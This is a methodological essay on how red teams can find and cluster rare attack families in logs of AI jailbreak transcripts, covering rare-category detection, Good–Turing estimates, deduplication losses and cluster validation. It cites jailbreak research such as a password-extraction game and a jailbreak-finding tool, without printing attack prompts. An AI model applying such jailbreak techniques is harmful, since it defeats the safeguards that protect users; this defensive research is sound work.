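*Nearest-Neighbor-Based Active Learning for Rare Category Detection* (He and Carbonell, 2007) distinguishes outliers, which are usually scattered, from rare categories, whose members often resemble each other and form a compact group. The ten invented transcripts are a rare category. Finding such a category requires searching for a small, dense group, which would be missed by scoring transcripts on how isolated they are.

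Pelleg and Moore show how this happens with 2,000 points in the shape of an X and 100 points in a small circle. Ranking the points by how badly they fit a statistical model puts the tips of the X first, so the expert has to label those before reaching the circle. Ranking by the model's uncertainty also fails. They had more success taking the worst-fitting points from each group in the model in turn. On a catalogue of 1.4 million sky objects, the expert would have had to label only 250 before seeing one from a class of 24. Choosing objects at random would take about 58,000 on average.

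He and Carbonell search directly for sudden changes in density. Their program counts the neighbours within a small radius of each point and requests a label for the point whose count most exceeds that of a point nearby. If the label is a category already found, the program widens the area it compares. The table shows how many labels each method needed to find at least one member of every category.

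| Data | Density changes | Pelleg and Moore's method | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 10 rare points among 1,010 | 3 | 35 | 101 |
| Abalone, 20 categories | 125 | 280 | 483 |
| Shuttle, 7 categories | 87 | 140 | 512 |

These are large savings, but none of the data is text. Each item in the two real datasets has only seven or nine numbers, whereas a text embedding has hundreds. Differences in density shrink as embeddings get longer, and shortening them with UMAP could shrink those differences further, because UMAP evens out density. The method also needs an estimate of each rare category's size, though errors of up to 20% did little harm. In a log full of copies, the densest spots would be duplicated templates, so deduplication has to come first here too.

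### Searching outward from one known attack

Once a reviewer has found one of the ten, the other nine are easier to find. The program can retrieve the nearest neighbours of the one found, ask the reviewer which ones belong, and use the answers to improve the next search. *FunnelAL* (Rostami and Goodwin, 2026) does this for images. It starts from one example that belongs to the wanted class and one that doesn't, and at first it shows the reviewer the most likely matches. When fewer of these are correct, it mixes in uncertain cases. Starting with uncertain cases slowed the discovery of matches.

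Finding more of what the team already knows can itself cause it to miss other attacks. In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) measured this kind of loss on a collection of social media comments, 1.34% of which were the target class, hate speech against religious groups. They gave a classifier 50 examples of the target class, all directed at Muslims, and 50 comments from outside it. They then used various rules to choose 1,000 more comments for labelling, and measured how much of the target class the classifier found in new comments.

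| Rule for choosing comments | Found, against Muslims | Found, against other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Those the classifier is least sure about | 10% | 2% |
| Random | 49% | 17% |
| Those least like the comments already labelled | 53% | 55% |

Selecting uncertain comments for labelling did worse than selecting at random. The classifier was confident, and wrong, about hate speech unlike its first examples, so this rule seldom selected any of it. Selecting unfamiliar comments avoided this problem. Under every rule, fewer than one in five of the comments the classifier flagged belonged to the target class. On a second dataset of news articles, where the target class was easier to recognise, every rule except random selection found 86 to 91% of the missing subgroup. A poor set of first examples therefore doesn't always matter, but a team can't easily know in advance whether it will. On the news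 articles, selecting unfamiliar texts found only 83 articles from the target class, compared with 219 for selecting uncertain ones, and a larger share of the articles its classifier flagged were false alarms.

*Gandalf the Red* (2025) describes a similar search in a log of more than 270,000 prompts from a game in which players try to trick a model into revealing a password. Some attack categories were too rare to find by labelling random prompts, so the researchers trained a small classifier for each category. At each step they labelled the prompt with the least certain prediction, and they stopped after 100 to 200 labels. For the rarest categories, they sometimes found their first examples by searching for prompts similar to a chosen text.

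That is a sensible way to count known categories, but it relies on the rule that did worst on the hate speech. To save computation, the search also covered only 1,000 prompts from each of 18 combinations of level and setup. If the combinations were equal in size, the sample had about a 50% chance of missing an attack that occurred ten times in the full log. A red team that searches this way should reserve some of its labelling for transcripts unlike any it has already labelled.

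### Good–Turing and the families not yet seen

Some attack families may be missing from the log altogether. The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next transcript will belong to one of them. Suppose that reviewers have sorted another log of 10,000 transcripts into families, and that 120 families occur exactly once. The estimate is the number of families seen once divided by the number of transcripts:

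120/10,000 = 1.2%

Of the log's 10,000 transcripts, 120 are the only ones from their families. Each of these would have been new if it had arrived last, which is true of 1.2% of the log. About 12 of the next 1,000 transcripts should therefore come from families that the log doesn't contain. The estimate doesn't measure how many such families exist or how much harm they could do.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same ratio to software bugs and treats it as a cautious upper bound, but it is cautious only on average. In a simulation of 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of the samples.

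*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a formal guarantee. For *n* independent draws, the estimate is within

1/*n* + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/*n*)

of the truth with probability at least 1 − γ. For 10,000 transcripts and 95% confidence, the margin is 5.1 percentage points, so the guarantee places the true chance anywhere from 0 to 6.3%. It has to hold in the worst case, and the actual error is usually much smaller.

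Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that the estimate also requires a record of every encounter, not a list with one entry per bug. A red team should therefore compute it before deduplication. If the log keeps only one representative of each family, every family occurs once and the estimate is 100%.

Splitting a family by its wording also creates false singletons. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that paraphrases left in separate groups push the estimate up. A wrong merge can push it down by hiding a true singleton. Garbled transcripts also count as new families, a problem *NOVA* (2026) describes for invalid outputs in general. If 50 of the 120 singletons are broken logs, the estimate for real attacks falls to 0.7%.

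### What copying does to the estimate

Good–Turing estimation assumes that every transcript is an independent draw from the same source. Attackers break this assumption when they resend their own prompts or copy each other's, so a new method that works seldom stays a singleton for long.

Suppose the 10,000 transcripts come from 500 attackers, each of whom chooses one method and sends 20 variants of it, and 120 of them use a method that nobody else uses. Even these methods appear 20 times each, so no family occurs only once and the estimate is 0%. Counting each attacker as one draw gives 120/500 = 24%. Another message from one of the same attackers will probably contain nothing new, but the next attacker has about a one-in-four chance of using a new method.

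The 24% is the useful figure for a red team deciding whether to recruit more attackers, but it is much less certain because the guaranteed margin for 500 draws is 23 percentage points. Counting by attacker also doesn't make the draws fully independent, since some people take their templates from the same website. The estimate applies only to the source that produced the log, so the old singletons may be a poor guide after a new defence or a change of attack tool.

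Fuzzing, a form of automated software testing, has the same difficulty. *STADS* (2018) applies Good–Turing to fuzzing and gives an example in which the chance that the next input does something new fell from 7 in a million after twelve hours to 0.8 in a million after a day. But many fuzzers build new inputs from earlier ones that reached new parts of the program, so their draws depend on what they have already found. The draws of an attacker model that learns from its successes similarly depend on its earlier results.

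### Measured losses in crash triage

Fuzzing also provides the closest measurement of what deduplication loses. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees and colleagues (2018) collected 57,142 inputs that crashed an old version of the program cxxfilt and ran them on 812 versions of its code. When a repair stopped an input from causing a crash, they assigned that input to the bug the repair had fixed, and they identified nine bugs this way.

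They then gave each crash a fingerprint based on the top three functions in the chain of calls that led to it. A tool that keeps one input per fingerprint would have reported 595 "bugs" instead of nine. It could also have lost real ones, because about 16% of the fingerprints occurred with more than one bug or with crashes that the researchers couldn't assign. Five of the nine bugs show the range:

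| Bug | Inputs | Fingerprints | Fingerprints found with no other bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 31,103 | 362 | 343 |
| H | 568 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 232 | 15 | 1 |
| I | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Bug G has no fingerprint of its own, so deduplication would discard it unless the tool happened to keep one of its two inputs. Bug I is also rare, with ten inputs, but it would survive because all four of its fingerprints are unique. In this program, a rare bug could be lost when its crashes looked like those of another bug. The same is probably true of attacks, most obviously when a severe payload appears in a popular template.

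The experiment covered one program and included no severity ratings for the bugs, so a red team can't use its 16% figure as an estimate. No comparable study of attack transcripts seems to exist, so the share of distinct, serious attacks that deduplication or clustering hides is unknown.

A team can measure how often its own pipeline loses rare, severe attacks by planting some. It could add 20 small groups of severe attacks, each containing one to ten transcripts, to a copy of the log, run every step, and count how many groups reach a reviewer. If 18 do, the 95% confidence interval for the survival rate is 68 to 99%. Many of the planted attacks should use templates that are already common in the log, because attacks in a distinctive style would be easier to find and would make the pipeline look safer than it is.

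## How can reviewers tell whether a cluster means anything?

A cluster can have different problems, and each needs its own test. Suppose a cluster of 80 transcripts is labeled "Role-play attacks". If half of them are translated requests with no role-play, the members don't belong together. If all 80 claim a medical emergency, they belong together but the label is wrong. If all 80 are role-plays that exploit five unrelated weaknesses, the cluster and the label are both fine, but the grouping won't help an engineer decide what to repair.

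A separation score such as the silhouette detects none of them, because it measures only whether the encoder keeps the clusters apart, whatever the reason. A cluster of 80 near-identical error messages can score close to 1. Clusters with a low score can still match the attack methods, and the PIAtlas clusters that matched them best had a silhouette of only 0.12. The score also ignores the label and the decision the team has to make. AMI is more informative, but it can be computed only when the attack methods are already known, and a team exploring a new log doesn't know them.

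### The intruder test

In 2009, Chang and colleagues tested topic models by showing readers a topic's most probable words along with one word that didn't belong. A reader might see "password", "login", "harvest", "account" and "credential". If most readers pick out "harvest", the other words have something recognisable in common.

A sensible list of words doesn't guarantee that a cluster's texts belong together, so some researchers now run the intruder test on the texts themselves. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, ran it on sentences from book reviews that they had clustered with BERTopic. In each trial, GPT-4.1 read four sentences from one cluster and one from another, and had to pick the one that didn't belong. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

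| Four members of the cluster | Intruder from a random cluster | Intruder from the nearest cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to the centre | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| Drawn at random | 77.4% | 72.4% |

Replacing central members with random ones lowered accuracy by 17 to 22 points, while taking the intruder from the nearest cluster lowered it by at most 5. Some correct answers are lucky guesses. If the model recognises the intruder in a share *q* of the trials and guesses in the rest, its accuracy is *q* + (1 − *q*)/5. An accuracy of 94.3% therefore corresponds to a *q* of 93%, and 72.4% to a *q* of only 66%.

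Majer and colleagues take these results to confirm that the clusters are coherent and separable. That is reasonable for the centres, but when the members were chosen at random, the judge, GPT-4.1, missed a nearby intruder in about a third of the trials. Either the clusters or the judge may be at fault, and the published examples include an error of each kind. In one trial, GPT-4.1 overlooked the only sentence of praise among several complaints. In another, the clustering had grouped opposite opinions of the same book. GPT-4.1 picked a true member that doubted whether the book deserved its place on must-read lists, while the other members recommended reading it.

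A cluster that mixes attack methods could show the same drop between central and random members. If 10% of the attacks use a different method, four random members include at least one of these 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). The reviewer then sees at least two attacks that look out of place and may pick the wrong one.

Reviewers have to see random members of each cluster. They should also see borderline members, such as transcripts with a low membership strength in HDBSCAN or nearly equal distances to two k-means centres, because these show where the category ends.

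In a cluster of phishing requests made by many methods, a request for malware stands out, so the cluster passes the intruder test even though its members share no method. A team that wants clusters of methods should choose an intruder that makes the same kind of request by a different method.

### ProxAnn: naming a category and then using it

Finding the intruder shows that the members have something in common, but not what it is. Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *PROXANN*, had people name a category and then apply it to new texts:

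1. The reader sees seven texts and 15 keywords from one topic or cluster, and writes a label for the category.
2. The reader scores seven further texts from 1 to 5 for how well they fit that category. These range from high to low in the topic model's own ranking.
3. The reader ranks the same texts by how typical they are.

The researchers sampled the first seven texts from all those above a cutoff, giving higher-ranked texts a better chance of being chosen. Using only the top-ranked texts can make a category look too narrow, so a reader might write "banning AR-15s" when the topic is gun control.

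They compared a reader's order with the model's using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Seven texts make 21 pairs. If 16 are in the same order and 5 are reversed, τ is (16 − 5)/21, or 0.52.

The study used 14,000 Wikipedia articles and 32,000 summaries of US Congressional bills. It compared BERTopic with MALLET, a 20-year-old implementation of LDA, and CTM, a topic model based on a neural network. Hoyle and colleagues tested eight topics from each tool on each collection, 48 in all. They recruited at least four people per topic and kept at least three after removing anyone who answered carelessly.

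On the Wikipedia articles, readers agreed most with MALLET's rankings, then CTM's, then BERTopic's, and for several BERTopic topics the correlation was negative. These ranking results aren't a good reason to switch to MALLET, because BERTopic is designed mainly to assign texts to clusters. On yes-or-no decisions about membership, BERTopic tended to agree with readers more often than the other two.

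The usual automatic coherence score was no help in identifying good topics. Its correlation with the human results was between −0.18 and 0.01.

When readers disagreed with each other, the topic was usually too broad or covered several themes. When they agreed with each other but not with the tool, the tool was more likely to be at fault.

Hoyle and colleagues then had language models follow the same steps, and estimated the probability that a model matches the other readers at least as well as a randomly chosen person does. On individual texts, this probability was 56 to 71% for GPT-4o mini and 22 to 53% for Llama-3.1-8B, so GPT-4o mini was a reasonable substitute for one reader.

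Comparing the quality of topics was harder. The highest correlation between a model's results and the human ones was 0.51, while the correlation between one person's results and the other people's was only 0.09 to 0.41. One reader, human or model, is therefore too few to rank clusters by quality. A model also can't replace a group of readers, because their disagreements are often the best sign of a bad cluster.

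### Can someone sort transcripts by the labels alone?

A team can test cluster labels by asking a person or model to assign new texts using only the labels. Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025) did this with 64 clusters in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the texts nearest each cluster's centre and some from neighbouring clusters, then wrote a label with a title, a description and rules for what belongs. Later, it was shown all 64 labels with one held-out text at a time and had to choose one label. It chose correctly 56% of the time, compared with 1.6% by chance.

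That is 36 times better than chance, but it still put 44% of the texts in the wrong cluster. Chance is also easy to beat with so many clusters, since a judge that correctly narrows the choice to two labels and then guesses between them is right half the time.

The pattern of errors is more useful than the total. Suppose 20 held-out transcripts come from a cluster called "Role-play", and 12 end up under other labels. If all 12 go to "Fiction", the two labels overlap or the clustering has split one attack family. If the 12 are spread over nine labels, the label is probably vague or the cluster's members have little in common. To check whether the central examples made the first set of labels too narrow, reviewers can write a second set from random members and repeat the test.

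Murray, Ni and colleagues (2025) used an easier test in *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents*. They compared labels written by GPT-4o with lists of twelve keywords, using 50 clusters from each of four scientific fields. An annotator saw a cluster's three most common journals and three of its most cited papers, then tried to pick its label from four options. The other three labels came from randomly chosen clusters, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

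| Field | Written labels | Keyword lists |
|---|---|---|
| Plant biology | 78% | 70% |
| Oncology | 82% | 90% |
| Artificial intelligence | 90% | 92% |
| Psychology | 82% | 94% |

Written labels did about as well as keywords overall, and the largest gap was six clusters out of 50. The annotators said they often chose a keyword list by finding the same words in a paper's title, without really understanding the topic. A reviewer could match "character, story, scene" to an attack in the same way without learning anything about its method.

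The test was easy in two other respects. GPT-4o had written the labels from the same journals and papers, and random wrong answers are easier to rule out than labels from neighbouring clusters. A red team should use transcripts that the labelling model hasn't read and include the neighbours' labels among the choices.

Murray and colleagues also describe an automatic check that a team can run before human review. It rejects duplicate labels and any label whose embedding is closer to another cluster's description than to its own cluster's description.

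### Do the clusters survive a new seed or sample?

A convincing cluster may still be an accident of one run. To check, a team can repeat the clustering 20 times, each time with a new random seed and a random 80% of the transcripts. For each original cluster, the team takes the members that are in the new sample and finds the new cluster with the highest Jaccard similarity to them, based on shared members instead of shared word sequences.

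Suppose 40 of a cluster's 50 members are in the sample, and the best match has 44 members, 36 of them from the original cluster. The similarity is 36/(40 + 44 − 36) = 0.75. If the 40 split into two clusters of 20 with no other members, the similarity is 20/40 = 0.5. The average over the 20 runs measures how stable the cluster is. There is no universal cutoff, but a cluster that averages 0.4 shouldn't count as an attack family without other evidence.

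Resampling can make small clusters look less stable than they are. With a minimum cluster size of 15, an original cluster of 18 will have fewer than 15 members in the sample about half the time, so HDBSCAN can't recover it from those members alone. Lowering the minimum to 12 for these runs keeps it in proportion to the sample size. The team should also draw each transcript at most once, because repeated draws add exact copies that create artificial dense spots.

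Reviewers can count instability against a cluster, but stability doesn't prove that it means anything, since eighty identical refusals will stay together in every run. Murray and colleagues kept the clusters fixed and reran only the labelling, ten times for each set-up. This measures how much the wording of the labels varies, not the stability of the clusters.

### How much should reviewers agree?

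Raw agreement can be misleading when nearly all the answers are the same. Krippendorff's α corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two reviewers decide whether each of 100 transcripts fits a category, and they agree on 90 and disagree on 10. If both say "yes" to all 90, and each says "no" to five of the disputed ten, chance alone would produce 9.5% disagreement. Then α = 1 − 0.10/0.095 = −0.05, which is no better than chance. If they instead both say "yes" to 45 and "no" to 45, and split the disputed ten the same way, chance would produce 50% disagreement and α is 0.80. Mixing transcripts from outside the cluster with its members lets reviewers show that they can tell the two apart.

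Hoyle and colleagues first checked that their task was clear by testing it on groups based on Wikipedia's own categories. Readers agreed with an α of 0.80 when scoring fit and 0.86 when ranking. Average agreement on the topic models' groups ranged from 0.44 to 0.74 for the Wikipedia articles and from 0.31 to 0.49 for the bills. Poor topics probably explain part of the drop, though the bills also require more specialist knowledge. The researchers told readers to give the answers most people would agree with and paid a bonus for matching the others' rankings, so a red team without such incentives may see less agreement.

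The wording of the question matters too. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) grouped factual claims by meaning. They asked two annotators to rate the quality of each cluster from 1 to 5, and to decide whether a claim left outside a cluster belonged in it. The annotators' quality ratings correlated at only 0.44, but they agreed on 87% of the decisions about outside claims. These numbers aren't directly comparable, but a concrete question about one text is probably easier to answer consistently than a general one about quality.

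Few tests check for members missing from a cluster, though a serious attack may be among them. Wright and colleagues used a language model, which they had checked against the human answers, to examine claims outside the cluster, and estimated that about 14% of those claims belonged in it.

### What JailbreakHunter's users were asked

None of these tests shows that people make better decisions with clusters than without them. The evaluation of *JailbreakHunter*, a 2024 tool for finding jailbreaks in large collections of chatbot conversations, came closer because experts used the tool for a real task. It is still instructive, although the models in the data are long out of date.

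*JailbreakHunter* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool in which a user first filters conversations, for example by language, model or signs of harmful content. The tool then shows them on a map with 666 known jailbreak prompts. The user can select a region, read individual conversations and compare a message with the known prompts. The researchers asked nine experts to look for jailbreaks in two public collections and then complete a questionnaire.

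All nine experts found some. One filtered a million conversations down to 399 and noticed a group of 28, of which 25 were successful attacks. The prompt he examined shared some words and a similar role-play with one of the 666 known prompts but used a different strategy, so he classed it as new to the list. An internet search showed that an earlier paper had already documented it, so a cluster that looks new may only be missing from the reference list.

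On a scale from 1 to 7, the experts rated the tool's ease of use at 6.0 for comparing success rates between groups, 5.1 for identifying jailbreaks and 4.9 for understanding what a group had in common. The average score on a separate usability questionnaire was 68.7 out of 100.

These opinions are encouraging, but the experts had no other tool for comparison, so the study can't show whether the clusters helped or whether most of the benefit came from the filter. Two of the nine experts had also advised on the design. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a larger and more varied evaluation is needed. A red team could run a fairer test by planting known families of attacks in a log. Half the reviewers would get the clusters and half a shuffled list, with the same filter and the same amount of time. The team would then count how many planted families each group found.

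### A review protocol for 40 clusters

Suppose HDBSCAN has sorted the 4,001 transcripts in the invented collection into 40 clusters and left 800 as noise. Two reviewers work independently and read 24 transcripts for each cluster. The numbers and cutoffs below are suggestions, not values measured to be optimal.

| Transcripts | Number | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| Random members | 6 | Can the reviewer name a shared method? |
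| Other random members | 6 | Do typical members fit that description? |
| Borderline members | 4 | Where does the category stop? |
| Members of the nearest clusters | 4 | Does the description exclude the neighbours? |
| Nearest noise points | 4 | Did the clustering leave members out? |

The reviewers don't see the cluster's label or whether the attacks succeeded. After reading the first six transcripts, each reviewer writes down the method those transcripts share and a rule for what belongs. The reviewer then reads the other 18 in random order, without knowing which group each came from, and decides whether each one fits the rule. The reviewer then sees the existing label and judges whether it describes the same method. Finally, the reviewer decides whether the cluster should lead the team to repair something, add a test, look for more examples, or do nothing.

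At a minute per transcript, this takes each reviewer 16 hours, or 32 hours in total, compared with 67 hours for one person to read the whole collection. It would take no longer for a collection of 40,000 transcripts in 40 clusters.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Both reviewers name the same method, at least 5 of the 6 later random members fit, and at most 1 of the 4 neighbours does | Keep the cluster |
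| The random members fit but most borderline ones don't | Keep the core and move the edge to the noise |
| The members follow two methods that the reviewers can name | Split the cluster and test both parts on unread transcripts |
| At least 3 of the 4 neighbours also fit | Consider a merger, or write a narrower rule |
| The reviewers agree on a method but the label names another | Keep the cluster and rewrite the label |
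| The reviewers can't agree on a method, or the members share only a source, a format or a refusal | Reject the cluster |

Reviewers who reject a cluster should return its transcripts to the pool and assign them one at a time, not delete them. If several noise points fit a rule, the team should search the rest of the noise for other matches. A third reviewer can settle disagreements. When a result is near a cutoff, reviewers should read more transcripts, because 5 fits out of 6, for example, is compatible with a true share anywhere from 44% to 97%.

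The sample is also too small to find rare attacks reliably. If 10% of a cluster uses a different method, a random sample of twelve will miss it 28% of the time. Each reviewer should also read the cluster's most severe transcript, whatever the sample shows.

Once the reviewers have settled the clusters, the team tests all the labels together on 200 unread transcripts, five from each cluster if there are still 40 clusters. A language model can sort the transcripts if people check some of its answers. The 20 stability runs require no reading and can come first, so that the reviewers know which clusters to doubt.

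If the team plans to treat a cluster as one weakness, it should also test a repair. Engineers can build a defence using half the members and try it on the other half. Suppose the attack success rate was 40% before the defence. If it falls to 5% on the first half and 8% on the second, the cluster was a useful unit for repair. If it falls to 5% on the first half but only to 35% on the second, the defence is probably overfitted to the examples used to build it. The team should then try a broader defence or split the cluster before counting it as one vulnerability.
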